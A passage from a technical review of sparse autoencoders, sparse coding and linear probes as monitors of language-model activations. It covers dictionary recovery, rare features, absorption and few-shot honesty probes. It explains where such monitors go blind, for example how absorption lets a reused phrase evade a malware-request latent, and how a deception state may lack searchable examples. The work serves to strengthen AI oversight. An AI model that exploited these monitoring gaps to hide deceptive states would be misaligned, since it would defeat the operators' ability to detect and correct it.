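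Subtraction cannot reduce τ below σ, so it helps little when most of the noise comes from outside the sparse model. Fletcher and colleagues find that at low signal-to-noise ratios the simple method needs only about four times as many dimensions as their lower limit for any decoder. Subtraction also helps little when few features are active, because there is little interference to remove from the linear probe's reading.

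A nonlinear decoder also reintroduces the sharp threshold. Its noise and its errors depend on each other, so the equations of Guo and Verdú can have several solutions. As the number of users rises, the system can jump from a solution with small errors to one with large errors. Their derivation relies on the replica method from statistical physics, which lacked a full proof when they wrote. In a monitor, such a jump would suddenly worsen detection of a single feature because the decoder no longer estimates the other features accurately. The decoder also needs the directions of the features it subtracts, whereas a linear probe needs only one direction and can learn it from labelled examples.

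## Why learned dictionaries fall short of the recovery threshold

The recovery thresholds assume a known dictionary A, but researchers must estimate a trained network's A from its activation vectors, without knowing which features produced them. If the estimate is poor, the decoder can fail even when the layer is far below its threshold.

### Identifying the features and identifying the dictionary

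When A is known, the only unknown for each activation vector y is the list of feature values z. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* calls this list the code, and distinguishes recovering the code from recovering the dictionary itself. The second problem is harder because both factors of the product Az are unknown. For any invertible n × n matrix M,

y = Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z),

so the dictionary AM explains the data as well as A does. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because M⁻¹z usually has many nonzero entries even when z has few. Only reordering and rescaling the features keep every sparse z equally sparse. Neither is a serious problem for a monitor, since its operator has to work out what each latent represents and set a threshold for it anyway.

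Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt an older theorem that makes this precise. It considers only dictionaries under which no two vectors with at most k active features produce the same y. Some set of

k · C(n, k)²

activation vectors then determines A up to order and scale, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. For 16 features with 3 active, that is 940,800 vectors. For a million features with 100 active, it is about 10⁸⁸⁶. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and the theorem doesn't say how to find the dictionary.

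Practical methods can work with far less data. Song and colleagues stored 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time, and trained SAEs on 50,000 vectors. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true ones. A standard SAE with a sparsity penalty reached 0.63. Both SAEs had the correct number of latents, and the TopK SAE also had the correct k. A designer doesn't know either value for a language model.

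Song and colleagues also argue that training pushes TopK SAEs towards the conditions of the theorem. Their argument requires the encoder to recover every sparse code exactly from the activation vector the decoder makes from it. If two or more features can be active together, exact recovery requires linear readouts with no interference. Such readouts cannot exist for all features when n exceeds d, so the experiment is better evidence for TopK than this argument.

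### How dictionary learning works

Classical dictionary learning minimises the lasso objective, summed over many activation vectors, by adjusting both the dictionary A and the codes. No column of A may be longer than 1. Without this limit, lengthening the columns and shrinking the codes could make the sparsity penalty arbitrarily small.

The usual algorithm holds A fixed and solves for the codes, for example with FISTA, then holds the codes fixed and adjusts A to reduce the reconstruction error, and repeats. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* calls this combination DL-FISTA. Each step is a convex problem, but the joint problem is not, so the algorithm can settle on a wrong dictionary. Known guarantees for such methods assume enough data and a starting dictionary close to the true one.

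An SAE replaces the first step with a single pass through its encoder. The encoder's weights are the same for every input, so it has to learn from the training data how to infer codes.

### New combinations of familiar features

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* compares these methods on synthetic data. A random Gaussian matrix maps n features to d dimensions. In each example, k features are active, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The task is to predict whether feature 1 exceeds 0.5.

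In the training data, feature 1 appears only with features from the first half of the list. Examples without feature 1 use the whole list. In the test on new combinations, feature 1 is always active and all the other active features come from the second half. Every feature in the test therefore appeared in training, but feature 1 never appeared with any of the others.

The main score pairs each latent with one true feature and averages the correlations between their values. A score of 1 means the method has recovered every feature up to order and scale.

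With the true dictionary, FISTA showed the transition that compressed sensing predicts. In tests with 50 to 200 features, 3 to 10 of them active, its score rose sharply to nearly 1 once d passed about 2k ln(n/k). For 100 features with 10 active, this is 46 dimensions, while the weak-threshold formula, which describes much larger problems, gives 33. DL-FISTA showed the same transition but needed more dimensions because it also had to learn the dictionary. The SAEs improved as d grew but levelled off at scores between 0.2 and 0.5, even where FISTA was nearly perfect.

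More data helped DL-FISTA but not the SAEs. With 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA's score rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed between about 0.35 and 0.45 with up to 100,000 examples. JumpReLU SAEs, which set latents below a learned threshold to zero, fell from 0.45 to less than 0.1.

The paper also varied the number of features, n, from 50 to 10,000. FISTA with the true dictionary scored at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones at every n. DL-FISTA did well up to about 500 features, but its score fell to about 0.3 at 10,000. Its scores on familiar and new combinations stayed close, while the SAEs did clearly worse on new ones.

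Linear probes also had trouble with new combinations. In training, feature 1 is absent when a companion comes from the second half of the list, so a probe can gain accuracy by treating such a companion as evidence against feature 1, but this evidence is misleading in the test. With 100 features and at least 1,000 examples, the probe was right on 68 per cent of new combinations, compared with 88 per cent for a classifier trained on DL-FISTA's codes and about 50 per cent for guessing.

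At the largest sizes, however, the probe did better than DL-FISTA. With 10,000 features, linear readouts had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the true values, yet the readout for feature 1 still had an AUROC of about 0.93 on new combinations. The paper cites this as an example of success on one label hiding a failure to recover the features. The AUROC matters more than the average correlation for monitoring a single feature, which depends only on that feature's label. But feature 1 is active in every example of this test, so the test measures whether a method can tell strong activation from weak, not whether it can detect that a feature is present.

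### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

An SAE can fail because its dictionary is wrong or because its encoder infers the wrong latents from a good dictionary. To separate the two causes, the paper kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replaced the encoders with FISTA. Scores remained between about 0.15 and 0.4, while DL-FISTA with its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. Changing FISTA's sparsity penalty helped only modestly. The paper concludes that the dictionary is the limiting factor, although it attributes the plateau across different values of d to the encoder.

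TopK SAEs are an exception to this conclusion at small sizes, where the encoder seems to be weaker than the dictionary. With 100 features, the TopK dictionary had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true one. With this dictionary, FISTA scored about 0.87 on new combinations. The TopK encoder scored only 0.35 to 0.45 in the experiments that varied the amount of data, and about half of the latents it switched on were wrong. With 5,000 features, the dictionary was wrong as well, with cosine similarities between 0.2 and 0.35, and only 3 per cent of the latents the encoder switched on corresponded to active features.

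The other SAEs may have failed partly because of their settings. In some tests where about a tenth of the features were active, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90 per cent of their latents. Their sparsity penalty in training was a thousand times smaller than FISTA's. The paper varied FISTA's penalty to check for this mismatch, but changing that penalty could not fix a dictionary learned with almost no pressure towards sparsity.

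The decline at large n may also be due to too few examples of each feature. The scaling experiment used 5,000 training examples and 10 active features at every size, so each feature was active in about 500 examples when n was 100, but in only about 5 when n was 10,000. With at least as many columns as examples, a dictionary can contain every training vector, scaled to length 1, and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single latent. By the triangle inequality, the sparsity penalty for this useless dictionary is never higher than for the true dictionary with columns of length 1. DL-FISTA's low score at 10,000 features is therefore weak evidence that it would fail with more data.

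Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained SAEs on a million vectors, with the number of active latents close to the true number of active features. The vectors had 768 dimensions and an average of 60 active features. In the tests below, all features were equally frequent. They too kept each SAE's dictionary and recomputed the latents for every vector with FISTA.

| SAE | Number of features | Similarity to true dictionary | Score with SAE encoder | Score with FISTA |
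|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Each explanation is therefore right under different conditions. When the dictionary is nearly correct, most of the remaining error comes from the encoder, and FISTA removes most of it, but a better inference method makes almost no difference if the dictionary is badly wrong. The SAEs failed even though these data had only 60 active features, far below the recovery threshold. For 12,288 nonnegative features in 768 dimensions, the weak-threshold formula allows about 156 active features if the dictionary is known.

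Replacing the encoder after training cannot show how much the original encoder damaged the dictionary during training. The encoder's latents determine how each training update changes the dictionary. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, point out that wrong latents can therefore produce a poor dictionary, which then limits the accuracy of later latents. So a bad encoder could be the original cause of a failure that appears to lie in the dictionary.

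### Features that shrink or vanish

Even with the right dictionary, a one-pass encoder can give wrong values. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse a simplified SAE with no bias and no sparsity penalty, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. They conclude that Aᵀ is an optimal encoder when the overlapping feature directions form opposite pairs or polygons. The latents are then

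f = ReLU(AᵀAz),

the same readout as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, but without a bias.

In one of their examples, two features with values 1.0 and 0.8 share a dimension in opposite directions, and a third with value 0.5 has its own dimension. The latents are 0.2, 0 and 0.5, so the weakest feature looks like the strongest. In another example, three features with values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 have directions 120 degrees apart. The latents are 0.3, 0 and 0, so the first feature has shrunk and the other two have vanished.

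Some of this loss happens before the activations reach the SAE. Feature values of 1.0 and 0.8 in opposite directions produce the same activation vector as 0.2 and 0, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. Similarly, (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) produces the same vector as (0.4, 0.2, 0). But if the true values are (0.4, 0.2, 0), ℓ1 minimisation with nonnegative values recovers them, while the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0) because its encoder loses the second feature.

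The claim that Aᵀ is optimal is too general. For the three directions at 120 degrees, an SAE with four latents can use the two coordinate axes and their negatives. Its latents do not correspond to the features, but it reconstructs every activation vector perfectly, which Aᵀ does not. Low reconstruction error alone therefore does not indicate that an SAE has found the true dictionary.

Cui and colleagues also prove that this SAE can recover all features when they are so sparse that two are almost never active at once. The proof assumes that no two feature directions have a positive inner product, so it does not cover layers that store more than 2d features.

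Their remedy starts from the difference between the error that an SAE minimises and the error in the features. For f = ReLU(AᵀAz), this difference is

‖A(z − f)‖² − ‖z − f‖² = (z − f)ᵀ(AᵀA − I)(z − f).

The off-diagonal entries of AᵀA are the overlaps between features. These overlaps let errors in different features cancel in the reconstruction. Cui and colleagues therefore give each coordinate of the activation vector its own weight in the loss, with lower weights for coordinates that mix more features. The true mixing is unknown, so they use variance as a stand-in and give more weight to coordinates that vary more.

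On synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the weighted SAE reconstructed the true features better than the ordinary one when many features were active, but there was less room for improvement on sparser data. On the language model Pythia-160M, stronger weighting raised an interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers, from starting scores of 72 to 80 per cent. To compute this score, one language model describes what activates a latent, and another uses the description to predict when the latent will be active. A latent can be easy to describe without matching a feature that the network uses. The weights would also help little in a layer whose feature directions are spread evenly over the coordinates, because every coordinate would mix about equally many features.

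Vafaii and colleagues prove a more general limit for on/off features with Gaussian noise. If a feature's direction is neither parallel nor orthogonal to some other feature's direction, no function of a single linear readout gives the correct probability that the feature is active for every y. They compare the problem to wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof is only indirect evidence about the sprinkler, but it makes the sprinkler less likely by making rain more likely. A decoder that compares explanations can make the same adjustment, but a single fixed readout cannot always do so. The proof concerns exact probabilities, so a threshold on one readout may still give good decisions.

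### Sparse coding during training

If the encoder degrades the dictionary during training, sparse coding should replace the encoder from the start. ConSDL, a method by Choi and colleagues, runs FISTA on each activation vector before every dictionary update. It then recalculates the values of the selected latents without the sparsity penalty, which had made them too small. The loss also penalizes latents that are active together and have nearly the same direction.

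ConSDL recovered both the dictionary and the feature values almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, which included up to 12,288 features and very unequal feature frequencies. DL-FISTA had failed with a similar number of features, but it had only 5,000 training vectors, compared with a million for ConSDL. The extra data may explain the difference as much as the changes to the method do.

Because real activations have no true dictionary to compare with, Choi and colleagues trained each method three times from different random starts and measured how well the results agreed. They used two vision models and two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. ConSDL's dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.84 between runs, and its latent values had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures were 1.9 and 13.3 per cent higher than those of the best SAE on each measure.

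Agreement between runs does not prove that a method has found the network's features. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gives essentially the same answer every time, but its directions are orthogonal, so they cannot match overlapping features. In Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, agreement between dictionaries had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary, but those data followed the sparse additive model exactly, and real activations may not.

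High agreement between runs can be misleading, as one of their own comparisons shows. On Pythia-160M, a version without the penalty on similar directions had slightly higher agreement than the full method (0.84 against 0.81), but 3,191 of its 12,288 latents were duplicates. Plain sparse coding, without either addition, had an agreement of only 0.29 and left 9,767 latents that were never active. Reasonable agreement doesn't always require sparse coding, since Song and colleagues obtained about 0.80 with TopK SAEs on language-model activations.

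ConSDL's latents were no better than SAE latents for classifying text. When Choi and colleagues chose five latents for this task, the AUROC on Pythia-160M was 0.78 for ConSDL and 0.80 for the best SAEs. ConSDL split some broad concepts into finer ones. For example, in a vision model, an SAE had a single latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five that responded to details such as bottle necks and bubbles. Without a true dictionary to compare against, it is unclear whether the finer latents are closer to the model's own features.

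The evidence that sparse coding recovers more is stronger for BeFOND, Vafaii and colleagues' method. BeFOND treats each latent as either on or off and repeatedly updates the probability that the latent is on, given what the other latents already explain. A second rule, which updates the dictionary, is designed to keep rare features from being learned more slowly than common ones. On synthetic data, BeFOND's advantage over SAEs grew as more features shared the same dimensions.

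Vafaii and colleagues then applied BeFOND to layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. BeFOND's latents were better than those of the SAEs they tested at detecting single concepts and at changing one attribute of the model's output without affecting others. With 524,000 latents, BeFOND detected concepts as well after about 6 million training tokens as published SAEs did after 8 billion. Its results kept improving as the number of latents grew from 16,000 to 524,000, while the SAEs largely stopped improving. This suggests that BeFOND finds more usable features and is not merely more consistent, although a latent can be useful without matching a true feature.

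DL-FISTA's gains on the same layer were smaller. With 16,384 latents, DL-FISTA averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy on eight text-classification tasks in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, compared with 94.6 per cent for a TopK SAE and 95.6 per cent for a probe on the activations themselves.

Such scores are indirect evidence about the dictionary. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs that came close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. The classification tasks also use the same kinds of text for training and testing. No public benchmark yet withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so sparse coding's advantage on new combinations in synthetic data remains untested in language models.

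## Why sparse autoencoders miss rare features

Most of the synthetic tests of dictionary learning described so far gave every feature the same frequency. In a language model, some features are active every few tokens and others once in many millions. An SAE can represent the common features well but have no latent for a rare one, even if the network stores it and the layer is far below its recovery threshold.

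### Rare features learn slowly

Suppose that a latent already fires on exactly the tokens that contain feature i, always with value 1, and that its decoder column differs from the true direction a_i by an error e. On a token with the feature, the reconstruction is off by e, and the gradient moves the column towards a_i in proportion to e. On every other token the latent is zero and its column gets no gradient. If the feature occurs on a share p of tokens, the average gradient is p·e. With a small learning rate η, gradient descent therefore shrinks the error by a factor of

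exp(−ηpt)

after t steps. A feature that is a thousand times rarer needs a thousand times as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

Vafaii and colleagues prove a version of this for a whole dictionary of on/off latents whose values stay fixed during the update. The slowest direction takes at least p_max/p_min times as long to learn as the fastest, where p_max and p_min are the highest and lowest activation frequencies. Many SAEs use Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. In a simplified analysis, Adam can reduce the ratio of learning times only to √(p_max/p_min). If the most common feature occurs on one token in ten and the rarest on one in 100 million, the first bound is 10 million and the bound with Adam is about 3,200.

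The calculation also assumes that some latent already responds to the feature. A ReLU latent that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it cannot start learning unless the training method has a way to revive it.

### Common features come first

Longer training helps with slow learning but does not help if there are too few latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat an SAE as a fixed budget of N latents to divide among features. Feature i is active with probability p_i and gets n_i latents, and the average loss is

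Σ_i p_i L_i(n_i), with Σ_i n_i = N.

In the simplest case, every feature has value 1 when active. A feature without a latent then adds 1 to the loss each time it occurs, while a feature with a latent adds only the sparsity penalty λ. Giving feature i a latent therefore lowers the expected loss by p_i(1 − λ), where p_i is the probability that the feature is active, so an autoencoder with N latents minimizes its loss by representing the N most frequent features.

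If the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss from features that an SAE with N latents leaves uncovered falls as 1/N^(α−1). At α = 1.5, an SAE with ten times as many latents reaches features about 32 times rarer and removes about two-thirds of that loss. The order in which an SAE learns features depends on their strength as well as their frequency, but not on how dangerous they are. Squared error grows with the square of a feature's value, so, ignoring the sparsity penalty, missing a feature with value 10 adds as much loss as missing one with value 1 that occurs 100 times as often.

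An SAE is more likely to miss rare features if it can keep reducing its loss by assigning more latents to common ones. It can cover a circular feature, such as the days of the week, with many latents that each respond to a short arc, and every extra latent reduces the loss a little. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most frequent feature could be covered this way, and every other feature needed only one latent. An SAE with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. It is unclear whether this happens in language models. When the toy features varied in strength as well as in position on the curve, extra latents soon stopped helping.

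### Five occurrences in 500 million tokens

Shi and colleagues list two published protocols that train each SAE on 500 million tokens. A feature that occurs once per 100 million tokens appears about five times in such a run. With batches of 4,096 tokens, the run has about 122,000 updates, and at most about five of them include the feature, each on one token out of 4,096.

If occurrences are independent, a feature with this frequency has a 0.7 per cent chance of never appearing in the run. For a feature that occurs once per billion tokens, the chance rises to 61 per cent. But real occurrences cluster, because a document that mentions a rare subject once often mentions it again. All five tokens may come from one document, and a latent that learns from them might respond to other peculiarities of that document.

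More training data gives the SAE proportionally more examples of the feature. Google DeepMind trained the wider SAEs in its public Gemma Scope collection on 8 billion tokens, which would contain the feature about 80 times. Five examples can be enough to train a linear probe, but only because they are labelled, whereas an SAE has to find the same five among 500 million unlabelled tokens.

### Coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet

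The rule that Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 implies that a concept had to occur about once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of getting its own latent in their largest SAE. The allocation model also gives a cutoff frequency inversely proportional to the number of latents when the i-th most common concept has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/i, as words do.

The SAEs had latents for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco but none for smaller places such as coffee shops and street intersections. All three sizes of SAE still explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in activations. Reconstruction quality is almost useless for measuring coverage of rare features, because omitting a feature that occurs once per 100 million tokens barely changes the average error.

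An operator who looks for a latent that represents a rare feature will probably find only one that represents something broader. A latent for hacking in general might fire on a particular new attack, but it would also fire on security lectures, news reports and crime novels. If the attack is rare, nearly all of the latent's alarms would be false.

### Training on narrower data

One early remedy was to make the rare concept common in the training data. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with a general SAE with 16,384 latents for the language model Gemma-2B. They used a sample of about 9,200 tokens from physics papers to find similar text in a large web corpus, then trained the SAE on the resulting 13.9 million tokens for another 1,000 steps. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords, especially when they tested the SAE on physics text in a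 different format.

They also tried replacing the average loss with

(1/t) ln(average of exp(t·L)),

where L is the loss on one example. A large t gives the worst-reconstructed examples most of the weight, and these are more likely to contain rare concepts. The resulting latents covered more concepts but allowed less precise control over each.

The specialised SAE covered a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers than an SAE given the same extra training on general web text. Muhamed and colleagues counted a token as covered if it was among the ten output tokens that some latent promoted most. This measures a latent's effect on the model's output, but reliable monitoring requires the latent to fire whenever the concept is present, and they did not measure that here.

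Retrieval can only collect examples that exist, so even a perfect search finds the feature only five times in a corpus of 500 million tokens, compared with about 100,000 times in a corpus of 10 trillion. The operator also has to know which subject to search for, which gives up part of the advantage SAEs have over probes. A dangerous state of the model itself, such as an intention to deceive, may have no subject matter to search for. Work in 2026 has instead concentrated on the training method, using synthetic data in which missed features can be counted.

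### Detecting the rarest quarter

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) introduced a benchmark with known features that are correlated, arranged in hierarchies and stored in superposition. They describe it as a lower bar, because an SAE design that fails on data built to fit the additive model is unlikely to work on a real language model. The standard version has 16,384 features, whose frequencies follow a power law. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents on it and assumed that they learn roughly the first 4,096 features on the list, in line with the allocation model.

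Vafaii and colleagues removed the shortage by giving every method 16,384 latents, one for each feature, in a 768-dimensional space. They scored detection by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a latent's activations that are correct) and recall, where 1 is a perfect score. They then retuned three of the methods to keep more latents alive and scored those methods again.

| Method | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | Latents that never fired | F1, rarest quarter, retuned |
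|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 8,092 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1,672 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.55 | 0.41 | 5,159 | 0.85 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.64 | 0.52 | 149 | – |
| Iterative inference with Adam | 0.85 | 0.73 | 570 | – |
| Matching pursuit | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 | – |
| BeFOND | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0 | – |

A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest latent activations across a whole batch instead of selecting them separately for each vector. A Matryoshka SAE also trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one. Matching pursuit selects one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next.

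The training settings explain much of the low scores in the first three rows. Half of the JumpReLU SAE's latents never fired, and retuning it with the same amount of data nearly quadrupled its score on rare features. Matching pursuit did well on the rare features without correction for frequency. Each retuned score comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three runs.

### Dividing out the frequency

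BeFOND's dictionary update addresses slow learning directly. Let D be the current dictionary and D* the one that best fits the current batch when the latents' inferred activation probabilities stay fixed. Let E be the n × n matrix of average products of latent values in the batch. Its diagonal contains each latent's average activation probability. Ordinary gradient descent follows

dD/dt = −η(D − D*)E,

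so the error in a rarely active column shrinks slowly. A natural gradient rescales each update by how much it changes the probabilities that the model assigns to the data. For this model, the rescaling multiplies the update by the inverse of a matrix E_p, which contains the same averages computed from the model's prior expectations:

dD/dt = −η(D − D*)E E_p⁻¹.

If E_p equals E, the two cancel and every error shrinks by a factor of exp(−ηt), regardless of the feature's frequency. If they differ by at most a proportion ε, the guaranteed rate falls by at most the same proportion. The theorem covers a single batch with fixed latent values, so it does not guarantee that a full training run will find rare features.

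An experiment gives more direct evidence that natural gradients help. BeFOND with natural gradients for both inference and learning reached an F1 of 0.28 on the rarest quarter of features after 1,000 updates. Both versions with ordinary gradients for the dictionary scored lower after 100,000 updates, although each version had its own settings.

The rare features in these tests are still far more common than the ones that worry operators. The rarest fires on about one sample in 2,000, so it appears about 100,000 times in a training run of 200 million samples and about once in each BeFOND batch of 2,048. A feature that occurs once per 100 million tokens is absent from nearly every batch, and rescaling an update cannot supply the missing information. When the feature does appear, a larger update also fits more of the noise in that one example.

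BeFOND's tests on Gemma-2-2B did not sort concepts by rarity, so its advantage on rare features has been shown only on synthetic data. Training also took 12 to 14 times as long as for a BatchTopK SAE. The method removes a handicap for features with thousands of examples, but nobody has shown that it works for features with only five examples.

### Absorption

Even when a concept has its own latent, that latent may not activate on some inputs that contain the concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) traces this to feature hierarchies, in which one feature occurs only when another does. For example, every "short" token also starts with S.

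Let feature 1 be the general feature and feature 2 the specific one, with orthogonal directions a_1 and a_2 of length 1. Both have value 1 when active, so an activation vector y that contains either of them is a_1 or a_1 + a_2. Shi and colleagues write out a family of SAEs with two latents, controlled by a number t between 0 and 1:

f_1 = ReLU((a_1 − t·a_2)·y), f_2 = ReLU(a_2·y),

ŷ = f_1·a_1 + f_2·(a_2 + t·a_1).

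When only feature 1 is active, the latents are (1, 0) and the reconstruction is a_1. When both are active, the latents are (1 − t, 1) and the reconstruction is

(1 − t)a_1 + a_2 + t·a_1 = a_1 + a_2.

The reconstruction is perfect for every t, but the latents sum to 2 − t on a token with both features. The sparsity penalty therefore favours t = 1. At that value, the first latent is zero whenever feature 2 is active, and the second latent's column has absorbed the general direction.

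If the general feature occurs on 25 per cent of tokens and the specific one on 5 per cent, moving from t = 0 to t = 1 lowers the average sum of the latents from 0.30 to 0.25. Many SAEs require decoder columns of length 1, which would raise the specific feature's latent to √2, but the sum would still fall to 0.27. At t = 1, the general feature's latent misses 20 per cent of that feature's occurrences.

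Chanin and colleagues saw the same outcome when they trained an SAE with four latents on four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, using the frequencies above. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When one feature occurred only with the most common feature, the common feature's latent stopped firing on those inputs. Because the features were orthogonal, absorption does not require superposition, and it can occur even far below the recovery threshold.

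### The word "short"

In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe on the same activations classifies it correctly. Instead, a latent for variants of "short" fires. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

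To check that the model uses this component, they set the second latent to zero and measured the difference in logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, between the correct first letter and the others. The difference fell by more than 6, while setting any other latent to zero changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from the second latent before setting it to zero, the effect was no longer significant.

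Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Across the Gemma SAEs, the average rate reached about 35 per cent of the tokens that the probe classified correctly. They consider their measure conservative because it counts only cases in which one other latent clearly dominates and the main latents do not activate at all. Shi and colleagues point out that the measure depends on hand-set thresholds, that nobody has estimated its false-positive rate, and that these tests cover only first letters.

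Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Widening an SAE is the obvious way to capture rarer features, but it also creates more specific latents that can fire in place of general ones.

A monitor built on one latent for a broad danger, such as requests for malware, could therefore miss requests for a type of malware that has its own latent. Lowering the alarm threshold would not help, because the general latent is exactly zero on those inputs. The misses would be hard to notice, because the inputs that activate the general latent most strongly would all be genuine malware requests. An attacker who found one phrase that evades the monitor could reuse it. A linear probe along a_1 avoids this problem, because in the construction above a_1·y is 1 with or without the specific feature. In the first-letter tests, no SAE latent matched the overall accuracy of the linear probe.

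An operator who wants to keep the SAE can monitor a group of latents and raise an alarm when any of them fires. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built such groups for image models by adding one latent at a time until the F1 against human labels stopped improving. The groups consistently matched the labels better than single latents did. Larger dictionaries improved the match, but their groups tended to respond less reliably when an image was edited to change only the target concept. Choosing the group also requires labelled examples of each type of danger, so the alarm still misses an absorbed type that nobody labelled.

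### Matched latents that never fire

Researchers often count a feature as recovered if some decoder column points in nearly the same direction. Bal tested whether the corresponding latent fires when the feature is present, using the toy network that stores 22 features in 8 dimensions. In a well-trained TopK SAE with 128 latents, all 22 features had a matching column, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 in absolute value. For two of them, the latent did not fire on any of 500 inputs that contained the feature. In a deliberately degraded SAE, 18 features had a match, and three of the matching latents did not fire.

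The two silent matches in the good SAE had similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998. Each belonged to a feature that the network stores in the opposite direction to another feature. The SAE had learned one column for the shared axis, and the absolute value of the similarity doesn't show which way the column points. Because of the ReLU, the latent fires for only one feature of the pair. A monitor built on such a match would miss every occurrence of its target and raise an alarm on the opposite feature instead. Checking the sign of the similarity is enough to detect this error.

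A latent can also be silent because it narrowly misses being one of the k largest that a TopK SAE keeps. In the degraded SAE, one such case changed the count from three silent matches out of 18 on Linux to four out of 19 on Windows, because the two versions of the software round numbers differently. Bal's headline figure, that up to 77 per cent of recovered features have silent latents, overstates the problem, because it comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 latents were silent but only one of those 17 had a similarity above 0.90.

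Steering can succeed even when a latent is silent, because the latent's column can be good enough to change a feature that the latent cannot detect. When Bal forced the latents of the opposite pairs to take negative values, the missing features appeared strongly in the network's output and the other features changed little.

Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 Small with 83 concepts, each defined by eight prompts with the concept and eight without. Only seven concepts had a match, even with the matching threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of the seven latents never fired. A single latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The sample is too small to estimate a rate for language models. An operator can easily screen a latent by running the SAE on known examples of the target and counting how often the latent fires, but examples of a rare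 dangerous state may be hard to find.

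## How activation probes perform when dangerous cases are rare

Developers can train a linear probe for a rare danger even if an SAE has not found a latent for it. They still need examples of the danger, and they have to choose a threshold that keeps false alarms from hiding the few real cases. Researchers have tested both steps, though mostly on data in which dangerous cases were common.

### Training on one to ten positive examples

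Tyagi and Heimersheim simulated an operator who has caught a model misbehaving only a few times. Their spam task used emails from the public Enron-Spam collection and activations from Gemma-2-9B. Their honesty task used Llama-3.3-70B and MASK, a benchmark in which a model first answers a neutral question, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and is then pressured to give a false answer. They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting ignorance instead of dishonesty.

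Each probe was trained twice, once with equal numbers of positives and negatives and once with all the available negatives. The table shows the average change from adding the extra negatives for the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is measured at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 |
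| Email spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| Text-message spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 |
| Text-message spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

The extra negatives helped most when positives were scarcest, and operators have an almost unlimited supply of them in ordinary traffic. But in the last two rows, where probes were trained on email and tested on text messages, the extra negatives reduced recall, perhaps because they fitted the probe too closely to harmless email. A monitor for a new kind of attack would face a similar change between training and use.

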